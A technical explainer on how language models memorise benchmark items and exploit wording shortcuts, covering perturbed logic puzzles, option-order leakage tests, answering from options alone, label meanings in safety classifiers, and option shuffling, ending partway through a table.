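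A model can recall answers only to questions in its training data, but it can use a pattern in the wording on any question from the same source. Suppose one question writer usually makes the correct option the longest. The table gives the expected results for three hypothetical models trained on this writer's questions.

| Test | Recalls the content of stored answers | Picks the longest option | Works out the answer |
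|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, options shuffled | Right | Mostly right | Right |
| New questions from the same writer | Chance | Mostly right | Right |
| Training questions, altered so that another option is correct | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Right |
| New questions from the same writer, with only the options shown | Chance | Mostly right | Near chance |

The simplest measure of recall is the difference between a model's scores on trained and new items. *From memorization to generalization* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the database codes of biomedical terms, and counted gains on trained terms as memorisation and correct answers on withheld terms as generalisation. This works for codes because a model can rarely work them out. But if a model can work out the answers, a higher score on training questions could come from recall or from better reasoning, and the researcher has to alter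 the questions to find out which.

### Logic puzzles with small changes

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied memorization with Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver's last word changes from "knave" to "knight", both men are knights.

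A program generated the puzzles and changed them in six ways. Two of the changes altered the logic by replacing one person's whole statement or one part of it. The program kept these puzzles only if they had a single solution that differed from the original one, so a model that repeated the memorized answer would be wrong. The other four changed the names, the order of the statements, or the words "knight" and "knave", in one case by swapping their meanings.

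The memorisation score combines accuracy on a set of puzzles with the consistency ratio CR, the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{still correct after the change}}{\text{total}}.$$

Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 450 of those 950 after the change. Its consistency ratio is 450/950, or 0.47, and its score is 0.95 × 0.53, or 0.50. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so researchers have to report accuracy alongside it.

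A model that reasons unreliably also scores above zero, even if it has memorised nothing. If it solves each version of a puzzle with probability $a$, independently of the other, its expected score is $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25. A higher score therefore needs another explanation, as long as the changed puzzle is about as hard as the original.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 200 two-person puzzles and 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score was about 50%, well above that limit. Changing a puzzle's logic gave higher memorisation scores than most changes to its wording, and scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. But on three-person puzzles, the consistency ratio was about the same for training and test puzzles, so there is little sign that the models relied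 on recall for these.

The highest score, about 80% for Llama 3 8B, came from swapping the meanings of "knight" and "knave". The models got almost none of the swapped puzzles right, and Xie and colleagues suggest they kept treating knights as truthful despite the new definition. That would be closer to a fixed label mapping, so the high score probably doesn't reflect recall of particular puzzles.

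### Memorisation and generalisation rising together

Fine-tuning also improved the models' accuracy on new puzzles, even when the training target contained only the answer. GPT-4o mini solved almost none of the eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the answers to 10,000 of them, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing every role would solve one in 256 on average. Fine-tuning on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people too.

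The memorisation score on the training puzzles rose during the same period, while the share of solved puzzles that the models failed after a change fell. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy. Suppose a model solves 20% of its training puzzles early in training and fails 90% of those after a change, for a score of 18%. If it later solves 95% and fails 60% of those, its score is 57%. It now solves more puzzles only in their original form, but the share of training puzzles it solves in both forms has also risen, from 2% to 38%.

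To test whether recall could explain the improvement, Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers. Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles when every training answer was wrong. Memorised answers alone could not explain this, and they suggest the model learned from the roles that were still right in each answer. But they flipped anywhere from one to all of the roles in each wrong answer, with each number equally likely, so a wrong answer to a five-person puzzle had only two correct roles on average. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o mini did not improve on five-person puzzles when all the answers were wrong, but did when at most half were.

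A model can memorise some items and work out others. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which solved puzzles a model would still solve after they were changed. Using the model's internal states, the classifier ranked a puzzle the model still solved above one it then failed about 70% of the time on three-person puzzles, compared with 50% for a random ranking. It is not accurate enough to label individual answers as recalled or reasoned.

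### Stable accuracy and rising perplexity

Memorisation can also increase with little change in test accuracy. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems was 75.6% after three passes over the training data and 76.4% after ten, but its perplexity on the test solutions was about 4.5 times as high after ten passes as after three.

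Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when a model gives the reference text a low probability. Accuracy measures only whether the final number is right. A model that has become very confident in one way of writing a solution can therefore give the reference solution a low probability and still reach the right number with a different solution. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorisation. It appeared sooner at higher learning rates, and also appeared at a low learning rate after enough training.

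A similar thing can happen when the target is a single letter. Suppose a model answers 75% of test questions correctly, giving the correct letter a probability of 0.9 on those questions and 0.1 on the rest. Its perplexity is 1.9. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.0003, the perplexity rises to 7.6, although the model's answers do not change. A developer who tracks only accuracy would not see this growing confidence in wrong answers.

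Ruan and colleagues found modest losses in accuracy. Average accuracy on six other maths tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, and nearly half of the drop came from one of them, the science and maths questions in MMLU. When the researchers added a neutral opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", average accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% for the earlier version and 72.4% for the later one. These results compare two versions of a single model, so they are suggestive at most.

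Ruan and colleagues report the same pattern on code and science questions. On GPQA, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 between the second and tenth passes, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. But guessing scores 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so accuracy had little room to fall.

### Removed answer options

Another way to test for recall is to delete part of a training question and ask the model to restore it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, removed one option at random from questions in two medical training sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. They asked fine-tuned models for another option that fitted the question and the three remaining options, then counted how often the answer exactly matched the removed text.

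The study's main result is that models regenerated 14% to 21% of the removed options, but models that had not been fine-tuned on these questions also regenerated many of them. The table compares two fine-tuned models with their baselines (for Llama 3, the released instruction-tuned version).

| Model and training set | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, MedQA | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B, MedMCQA | 11.3% | 16.5% |
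| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MedMCQA | 14.2% | 21.0% |

The increase is three to seven points, much less than the headline figure. The baseline models may have seen the questions during earlier training, since the developers haven't published all their data. Some options are also easy to guess. If three options are common antibiotics, a model with medical knowledge has a fair chance of naming the fourth. Fine-tuning could improve such guesses without any recall, by teaching the model what the options in these exams look like. Removing options from held-out questions as well would show how much of the increase comes from better guessing.

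A model's ability to regenerate a missing option also doesn't show that recall helps it answer. The missing option is usually a wrong one, and a model may remember the text of all four options without remembering which is correct. Fine-tuning did improve answers to held-out questions. For example, the score of Meditron 7B, a medical version of Llama 2, rose from 27.0% to 47.1% on the MedQA test set.

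Some memorisation started well before overfitting. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical version of Llama 3 on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses. The share of records from which it repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens rose substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the loss on held-out records kept falling until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, this share rose from 7.5% to 11.6% and diagnostic accuracy declined. Stopping when the held-out loss is lowest therefore limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it.

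### Using option order to detect leaked questions

Option order can reveal whether a model has already seen a benchmark question. A model trained on the planet question with its options in the order Venus, Mercury, Earth, Mars should assign that text a higher probability than the same question with its options in another order. The method measures these probabilities, so the model doesn't have to answer the question.

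In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) compute the log-probability a model assigns to a question followed by its four options, in all 24 orders of the options. They flag the question as leaked if the original order has the highest log-probability. If no order is more natural than the others, a question the model has never seen should be flagged by chance one time in 24, or 4.2%.

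To test the method, they took 1,000 questions from a benchmark, trained a model on 500 of them as ordinary text, and checked which of the 1,000 the method flagged. They did this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU and with Qwen2 7B on CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark. The last column of the table follows from their published accuracy and recall.

| Model and benchmark | Passes over the data | Trained questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
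|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 1 | 62.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 3 | 93.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 5 | 94.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, CMMLU | 1 | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, CMMLU | 3 | 82.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B, CMMLU | 5 | 97.8% | 4.6% |

On CMMLU, the share of other questions flagged is close to the expected 4.2%. On MMLU, it is more than four times as high. One possible reason is that some MMLU questions have options with a natural order, such as numbers, and a model would assign a higher probability to 0, 1, 2, 3 than to 2, 0, 3, 1 even if it hadn't been trained on the question. Some of these questions may also have been in Llama 2's pretraining data.

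A question may be flagged because its options are in a naturally probable order, even if it did not leak. Such an order should affect all models, so comparing them on the same questions helps to rule it out. On CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question, the method flagged 42% of questions for Qwen2-72B, compared with one in 120 expected by chance. Ni and colleagues report that the rates for the Qwen models were almost ten times those for other models. This difference is much stronger evidence of leakage than a high rate for one model would be.

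Testing every order becomes impractical with more options, since ten options have over 3.6 million orders. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing only two options at a time, which takes 90 prompts for ten options. The paper compared detection methods on 300 leaked and 300 other questions, using the F1 score, which combines the share of leaked questions found with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every question would score 67%. On MMLU, testing every order scored 79% to 85% across four models, and the two-option version scored 83% to 87%. A third method, which asks the model to write out the options and compares them with the originals, scored 82% to 88% and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

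That last method also flags questions whose options are easy to guess. MMLU's moral scenarios repeat the same four options ("Not wrong, Not wrong" and so on) in every question, so a model that has seen a few of these questions can write the options for the rest. A flag also doesn't mean that the model will answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 51% of its flagged MMLU questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 64%.

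### What the order test misses

The test can miss a question that the model has seen only once. After one pass over the data, the test found barely a quarter of the leaked questions for Qwen2 7B. It also fails if the training copy listed the options in a different order from the benchmark. For this case, Ni and colleagues flag a question if the model assigns any one order of the options an unusually high probability compared with the others. After one pass, this method was right about half the time, no better than chance. After ten passes, its accuracy reached 80% for Llama 2 and 85% for Qwen2.

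Reshuffling the options on each pass should weaken the signal further, because no single order would stand out. The model could still memorize the content of the correct answer.

Tests based on option order may also miss recall after supervised fine-tuning. Both groups trained their models on leaked questions as running text, so the loss included the option list. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning masks the prompt, so the loss does not directly train the model to predict the options in their original order. The model could learn that "Mercury" answers the planet question without assigning the original list a higher probability. Altering the questions, as Xie and colleagues did, is a better way to detect recall after such training.

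In one reported case, the original-order test failed to detect items a model had trained on. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, trained Llama 2 7B for three passes on 5,000 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The test flagged 4.0% of these items, almost exactly the chance rate, and about 12% of 5,000 MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. Hidayat and colleagues used the same test on HellaSwag after ten passes and got F1 scores of 78% to 96%. The number of passes and the way each group wrote out the training items may each explain part of the difference.

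Cao and colleagues propose a different test. They remove the question, shuffle the options four times, and flag an item if the model picks the correct content at least twice. The test flagged 84.7% of the HellaSwag items the model had trained on, and 76.4% of its flags were correct. However, the unseen items used for comparison came from another benchmark. A model trained on HellaSwag may have learned what correct continuations look like in general, and would then do well on HellaSwag items it had never seen. Held-out HellaSwag items would have been a better comparison.

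### Answering from the options alone

Language models can answer many benchmark questions well above chance with the question removed. Cao and colleagues tested this with 17 base models from 2023 and 2024 on six benchmarks. Given only the four options, InternLM-2.5 7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% with the full item. Qwen2-72B scored over 50% on four of the benchmarks without the questions. The models did no better than chance in subjects where the options are all alike, such as algebra questions with numbers for options.

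Letter and position preferences contribute very little to these scores. On ARC, shuffling the options changed the models' average accuracy from 38.4% to 38.2%.

The models seem to use the options together. Without seeing the questions, Qwen2-72B answered 48.8% of MMLU correctly. Its accuracy fell to 35.3% when Cao and colleagues kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. They conclude that the models had memorised the original combinations. But the options may also reveal what the question was. For example, four planets suggest a question about planets, and replacing three of them with random nouns removes much of that clue.

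Another experiment separates recall from general regularities more directly. Cao and colleagues picked 30 subjects from a benchmark, trained a model on 15 of them, and compared its accuracy on those 15 and the other 15 when it was not shown the question.

| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before → after | Other subjects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
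| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

The rises of 8.8 and 2.4 points on the other subjects can't come from recalling those subjects' questions. They may come from a general regularity in wording or from practice with the format. The much larger rise on the trained subjects is probably mostly recall, although some of it could come from a regularity specific to a subject. Holding out some questions from each trained subject would separate recall from subject-specific regularities.

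Even small fine-tuned models can learn to pick correct answers from regularities in the options, without recalling the answers from training. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions about images, with neither the image nor the question shown. The paper also suggests that the growing use of language models to write the wrong options makes the problem worse.

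A model that scores well without the question may still use the question when it has one, as *Answer Matching* also points out. A high score without the question doesn't always indicate a fault in the benchmark either. If one option is "Whales are mammals" and the others are false statements about whales, a model that knows about whales can answer without the question. It therefore matters how a model succeeds without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, has three strong models answer from the options alone and takes a majority vote. Models were much more accurate on the full versions of questions that they could answer from the options, but slightly less accurate on those that the toolkit classed as having shortcuts.

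*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that making models reason for much longer did not significantly raise their accuracy when they saw only the answer options. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy more when models saw the question as well, so at least in that case most of the gain depended on the question.

### Answering questions about a video without the video

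Fine-tuning can strengthen a wording shortcut even after developers filter the training data to prevent it. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about short videos from the Something-Something v2 (SSv2) collection. The options described actions that could be confused, such as moving an object left or right.

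Before training, the researchers asked the base model each question three times without the video, with the options in a different order each time. They removed the questions it answered correctly all three times, which left about 57,000 training questions. They filtered the test questions the same way. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on SSv2 and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely worded options.

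| Test set | Input | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | Video and text | 49.1% | 89.6% |
| SSv2 | Text only | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Video and text | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Perception Test | Text only | 21.3% | 38.3% |

On SSv2, fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy with the video, but the model could also answer half of the questions without it. This rise in text-only accuracy appeared in the first pass over the data and with only 1,000 training questions. It was at least 20 points in all seven models tested. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17 points, while accuracy with the video did not change. An ordinary test on either benchmark would not reveal the rise in text-only accuracy.

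The filter failed because it removed only questions that the base model could already answer from the text. The remaining questions could still contain patterns that the base model had not learned to use, and fine-tuning taught the model to use them.

The filter also makes the increases look larger than they are. It removes questions that the base model gets right without the video, so the base model's text-only accuracy on the rest will be low, and on SSv2 it was below chance. A fine-tuned model that guessed at random would score higher. Perception Test questions normally have three options, so chance would be 33%. If that holds for the filtered set, this selection effect could account for about 12 of the 17 points, and the fine-tuned model was only five points above chance. On SSv2, the text-only score of 49.8% is too high for selection to be the main explanation.

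On Perception Test, the gap between accuracy with and without the video shrank from 39.8 to 22.8 points. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut displaced some of the model's use of the video, but the gap could shrink without any change in that use. If the model can now answer some questions from the text that it could already answer from the video, text-only accuracy rises and accuracy with the video stays the same.

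Their other evidence that learning the shortcut does harm is stronger. They repeated the training while keeping the weight changes out of the directions that text-only inputs mainly use. This version improved nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning on SSv2, with a much smaller rise in text-only accuracy, and improved more on six benchmarks it had not trained on. Most of the improvement on SSv2 therefore didn't require the shortcut, and learning it probably kept the model from learning something that transfers better to other videos.

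## Label meanings that persist when the label list changes

A classifier can recognise what a message is about and still give the wrong label if that label meant something else in training. Suppose a developer trains a classifier with "1 = violence, 2 = fraud" in every prompt. The model can learn to write 2 for any message about fraud without reading the list. Another team then swaps the two numbers in the prompt. The table compares three hypothetical models. Each either can always tell violence from fraud or doesn't need to.

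| List in the prompt | Message | Correct answer | Follows the prompt | Fixed mapping | Always answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = violence, 2 = fraud | Violence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 = violence, 2 = fraud | Fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 = fraud, 2 = violence | Violence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 = fraud, 2 = violence | Fraud | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On a balanced test set, the model that always answers 2 scores 50% with either list. The model with the fixed mapping scores 100% with the original list and 0% with the swapped one. Label bias pulls accuracy towards chance, while a fixed mapping can push it far below. (Remembered labels can do that too, so the test needs messages that the model has not trained on.)

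A real model may follow the prompt on some messages and the trained mapping on others. If it classifies a share $a$ of messages correctly with the original list, and follows the trained mapping on a share $m$ whatever the message, its accuracy after the swap is

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,(1-a) = a - m\,(2a-1).$$

With $a = 0.95$, a fall to 32% means $m$ is 0.7. A fall to 50% is ambiguous, because a model so confused by the swap that it guesses would also score 50%.

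Longer lists can separate these cases, but accuracy alone becomes a poor guide to whether the model still uses the old mapping. Suppose there are six categories, each category's number shifts by one, and the model is right 90% of the time with the original list. If it follows the old mapping on half of the messages and the new one on the rest, it still scores about 46%, well above the chance rate of 17%. The researcher therefore has to count how many answers match the old meaning. Here about 46% do, compared with 17% for a model that guesses.

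### Shuffling category numbers in safety classifiers

Developers of content-safety classifiers have good reason to prevent a fixed mapping between labels and meanings, since their customers have different rules. The classifier in *Llama Guard* writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, adds the numbers of the violated categories. Its developers shuffled the category numbers across training examples and changed the targets to match. They also dropped random categories that an example didn't violate. In other cases they dropped every violated category and changed the target to "safe".

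Shuffling removes the benefit of learning a fixed mapping from categories to numbers. If the numbers stay constant, a model that recognises fraud can reduce its loss on the category number to zero without reading the list. But if six categories are shuffled so that every number is equally likely, the best it can do without the list is to give each number a probability of one in six, for a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79.

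However, shuffling the numbers doesn't change the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. Fraud is unsafe under every numbering, so the model could still learn to call all fraud unsafe, even when the prompt no longer lists it. Removing the violated categories from the prompt in some examples penalises this shortcut.

Newer classifiers use similar methods. *GLiGuard* (2026) shuffles the candidate labels at every training step to keep the model from favoring certain positions, and drops each label with probability 0.15. With ten labels, about 80% of training prompts would lack at least one.

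*SingGuard* (2026) describes a family of text and image classifiers from Ant Group, trained on prompts in which the rules vary. Some prompts contain the full set of rules, and others a subset, a single rule or a reworded version. The rules may appear as full text or just titles, with numbers or changing letters. The developers also widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions, then recomputed the correct verdict, so the same message could be unsafe in one example and safe in another.

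### Whether safety classifiers follow a changed list

A classifier trained to apply rules from the prompt may not change its verdict when a rule is removed. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took unsafe examples and removed only the rules they violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model fine-tuned to apply user-supplied rules, switched in only 36%.

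Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about rules. The test doesn't establish this, because they compared DynaGuard with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rather than the model it was fine-tuned from. Qwen3-4B rarely flagged violations correctly even with all the rules present (its F1 score was 26.9%), and a model that leans towards "safe" has an advantage in this test. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the same content, since prompts in this benchmark contain 13.8 rules on average. When the researchers removed all the rules, DynaGuard defaulted to "safe", so its verdicts depended on the list to some extent.

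*SingGuard* includes a more informative test, which both adds and removes rules. The test has 500 examples of each of four kinds. All the prompts also contain rules that don't apply to the content. The table gives the accuracy of a general-purpose model and of SingGuard when it reasons through the rules before its final answer.

| Content and rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
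| Normally unsafe, and a rule forbids it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally unsafe, but no rule forbids it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Normally safe, but a rule forbids it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Normally safe, and no rule forbids it | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard did better only where the correct verdict was "unsafe". A general tendency to answer "unsafe" would explain little of this, because it would have lowered accuracy on the other two kinds of case by much more than two or three points. Assuming every error was the opposite verdict, a matching rule raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts on normally unsafe content by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 48 for SingGuard.

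But the old meaning of "unsafe" persisted. When no rule applied, SingGuard flagged 28% of the normally unsafe content and only 8% of the normally safe content, a gap of about 19 points that is close to Qwen's 21. The training helped the classifier enforce the rules in the prompt but didn't help it ignore risks that those rules leave out. The improvement in enforcement may be smaller elsewhere, because the developers built the training examples and the test around the same four kinds of change.

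Some evidence suggests that varying the rules in training helps. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier on 40,000 examples and aimed never to show it the same list of rules twice. A version that answered directly scored 68.1% on a test with shuffled and removed rules, compared with 59.5% for DynaGuard-4B. However, the two training sets also differed in other ways, and the larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%.

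These tests score the verdict, not the category number, so they don't show whether a classifier would confuse two categories whose numbers were swapped. An operator who changes the list has to test for that separately. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the report on another safety classifier, advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and tune the model again. It says they can edit the prompt instead, but warns that the new policy needs fresh validation.

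### Fine-tuning with numbers and arbitrary symbols

Fine-tuning can teach a model an unusual meaning for a label. *SALSA* (2025) compared several ways of assigning labels to the classes of RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was lower when a label's ordinary meaning clashed with its assigned class. After fine-tuning, accuracy was similar for all the assignments, including the misleading ones. These results don't show whether a model would abandon the learned mapping if the prompt changed.

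In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on seven classification datasets using about ten types of prompt. They then tested every trained model with every type, so the labels sometimes changed between training and testing. Most prompts asked for a category name, such as "joy", but one type assigned each category a number ("sadness: 0, joy: 1") and asked for the number.

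When the training and test prompts matched, the model trained on numbers was about as accurate as the one trained on names, with a difference of at most 1.1 points on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, about the relevance of search results, the model trained on numbers scored 64.4% and the one trained on names scored 67.4%, though the latter score is 65.3% in another table in the paper.

Changing the type of label after training sharply reduced accuracy. The next table gives accuracy on EIC, a dataset with five categories of sentence edits. For the last column, the researchers compared the probabilities of the category names instead of letting the model write an answer.

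| Training labels | Asked for a name | Asked for a number | Most probable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 82.7% | 0% | 63.6% |
| Numbers | 10.7% | 83.2% | 75.3% |

The model trained on names never gave a number in the required format. The model trained on numbers had a similar problem giving names, although the last column shows that it could still match most edits to the right name. When asked for names on a dataset of 10,000 search queries with 33 categories, it got none right. Random guessing would have got a few hundred right, so it probably kept writing numbers.

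This failure is a habit of giving a certain kind of answer, not a fixed label mapping. The prompts with numbers always gave each number the same meaning, so He and colleagues did not test whether the model would follow a swapped list. One result suggests that the model keeps some ability to use the list. A model trained on names and their definitions gave a number for 26% of the EIC items when asked for one, and 82% of those numbers were correct. It had not been trained to answer with numbers, so it must have found their meanings in the prompt.

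Symbol tuning (2023) is designed to strengthen that ability. It fine-tunes a model on prompts containing labelled examples, with the usual label names replaced by arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out each symbol's meaning from the examples. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to a model that accepts speech and text. It permutes the class definitions in every training batch, so "neutral" might mean approval in one batch and criticism in the next. In both methods, as in the shuffling of category numbers, remembering a label's meaning is of little use on the next example. Replacing each name with a constant number, as He and colleagues did, still lets the model learn a fixed mapping.

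### Meanings that labels have before fine-tuning

Words such as "positive" have a meaning to a language model before fine-tuning. Several studies have tested how easily a prompt alone can override such meanings.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight worked examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews labeled NEG. The models didn't learn to reverse the labels. With eight correct examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of reviews in one dataset correctly. With eight reversed examples, only 52.6% of its answers matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would produce.

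The study's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence of anything, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which no answer can do. The prompts also kept asking the model to classify each review as POS or NEG and never stated that the labels had changed meaning, so a model that ignored the examples was arguably following the instruction. An operator who swaps two categories in a written list gives the model much clearer information.

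When the prompt states new label meanings, the results depend on the task and the size of the change. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) found that models given swapped or altered definitions often fell back on their own understanding, especially in general tasks. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that models followed substituted definitions of toxicity. One substitution replaced a definition that covered any disruptive behaviour in a game with a definition of hate speech, which requires an attack on someone's identity. These definitions overlap, so following the wrong one is much easier than reversing a label. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, so a confidence score would not alert an operator to a wrong definition.

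The reversed-scale test in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* is closest to the swapped category numbers. The prompt defined 1 as "very negative" and 5 as "very positive" in one run and reversed these meanings in the other, with 25 worked examples relabelled to match. A model that ignored the reversal would change every prediction except "neutral". None of the ten models changed more than 19.5% of its predictions, so they mostly followed the new scale. Some of the changes were noise. With random sampling, GPT-5.4 changed 10% of its predictions when the scale was reversed and 5% when the prompt stayed the same.

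Two variations tested on Qwen3-8B suggest when old label meanings are harder to override. Replacing the numbers with words raised the share of changed predictions by 59.5 points. If the researchers reversed the words in the same way as the numbers, this would be consistent with words having stronger prior meanings. Keeping the numbers but removing the description of the scale raised the share by 48.8 points. Without that description, the model had to infer the reversal from the examples alone, much as in Krishna Kumar's experiment.

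We can't tell from these studies how strongly fine-tuning ties a label to a meaning, because a model that fails when two label words swap meanings may have failed before fine-tuning too. Researchers should therefore run the same test on the base model. Category numbers make a cleaner test than words because the number 1 has no ordinary connection with violence.

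## Training and inference methods that reduce the dependence

Option shuffling, the simplest remedy, randomizes the order of the options in each training question and changes the target to match. This breaks the correlation between an option's position and its correctness. It also breaks the correlation between letter and correctness if the letters stay in alphabetical order and only the contents move. If each letter moves with its content, as in "B. Mercury", a model can still learn that B is usually right.

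Shuffling the answer options once before training balances the correct answers across the letters, but each question keeps the same correct letter, which a model can memorise over several passes. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tests reshuffling the options for every question on every pass. With four options, a letter memorised on one pass is then wrong three times out of four on the next.

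In the simple classifier, shuffling makes A correct on about a quarter of the questions, so training lowers A's intercept as long as the model's average probability for A is above a quarter. Once the model answers the training questions confidently and correctly, that average is about a quarter whatever the intercept, so training stops lowering the intercept. Part of an existing preference for A can therefore remain and affect the answer only when the content doesn't decide it.

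### A decision model with and without shuffling

*Maya a1* measures the effect of shuffling on a decision model with 421 million parameters, which reads the whole list of options in one pass and scores each one. The test used 951 questions, with three or five options in every rotation or 12 options in six random orders. The last column gives the probability of the most favoured position divided by that of the least favoured, from a separate test with 12 identical descriptions.

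| Version | Answers that flipped | Average accuracy | Most to least favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on 2,818 relevant examples. Shuffling added 4.2 points, but that figure is uncertain. Four shuffled runs with different random seeds had flip rates of 7.2% to 9.6%, which overlaps with the range of 8.6% to 13.8% for three unshuffled runs. The averages differ by 2.8 points.

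Shuffling also had less to correct here than it would in position-confounded data. The correct answers were spread evenly over the classes, so each position was correct equally often. But the fixed order always put each class in the same position, such as "billing" first, so a model could link messages about invoices to the first position.

When the options had identical descriptions, shuffled training reduced the imbalance between positions but did not remove it, as the classifier predicts. The model trained without shuffling happened to be more even. On real 12-option questions, position had no detectable effect on accuracy after shuffled training. The shuffled model still changed its answer on 10.7% of those questions across 24 orders, but these changes no longer measurably favoured particular positions.

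In the parallel layout, every option starts at the same position number, and the options cannot attend to one another in the encoder, the main part of the network. The encoder therefore has almost no information about their order. The layout did not remove the model's preference for certain option names.

These results are limited as evidence about ordinary supervised fine-tuning because the training loss combined cross-entropy with a term resembling reinforcement learning, and because a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the examples and their labels. A second call to the same model had to agree with each label. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with 94% to 99% of the test labels, but no person checked them.

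### Accuracy in the worst order

Testing a few rotations of the answer options can miss an order that makes a model fail. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried the possible option orders for each question until the model made a mistake, and counted a question as correct only if the model got every order right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, and on the medical questions in MedMCQA, either in the original order or with permuted copies added.

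Random guessing alone makes this score lower than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers a share $k$ of four-option questions in every order, and makes a new random guess on the rest each time the options are reordered. It scores $k + (1-k)/4$ in one order, but about $k$ when it must be right in all 24. The last column gives the $k$ that fits each model's accuracy in the original order.

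| Test set and training | Original order | Right in every order | Expected after removing luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, no fine-tuning | 47.0% | 8.0% | 29.4% |
| ARC, original order | 51.4% | 15.0% | 35.2% |
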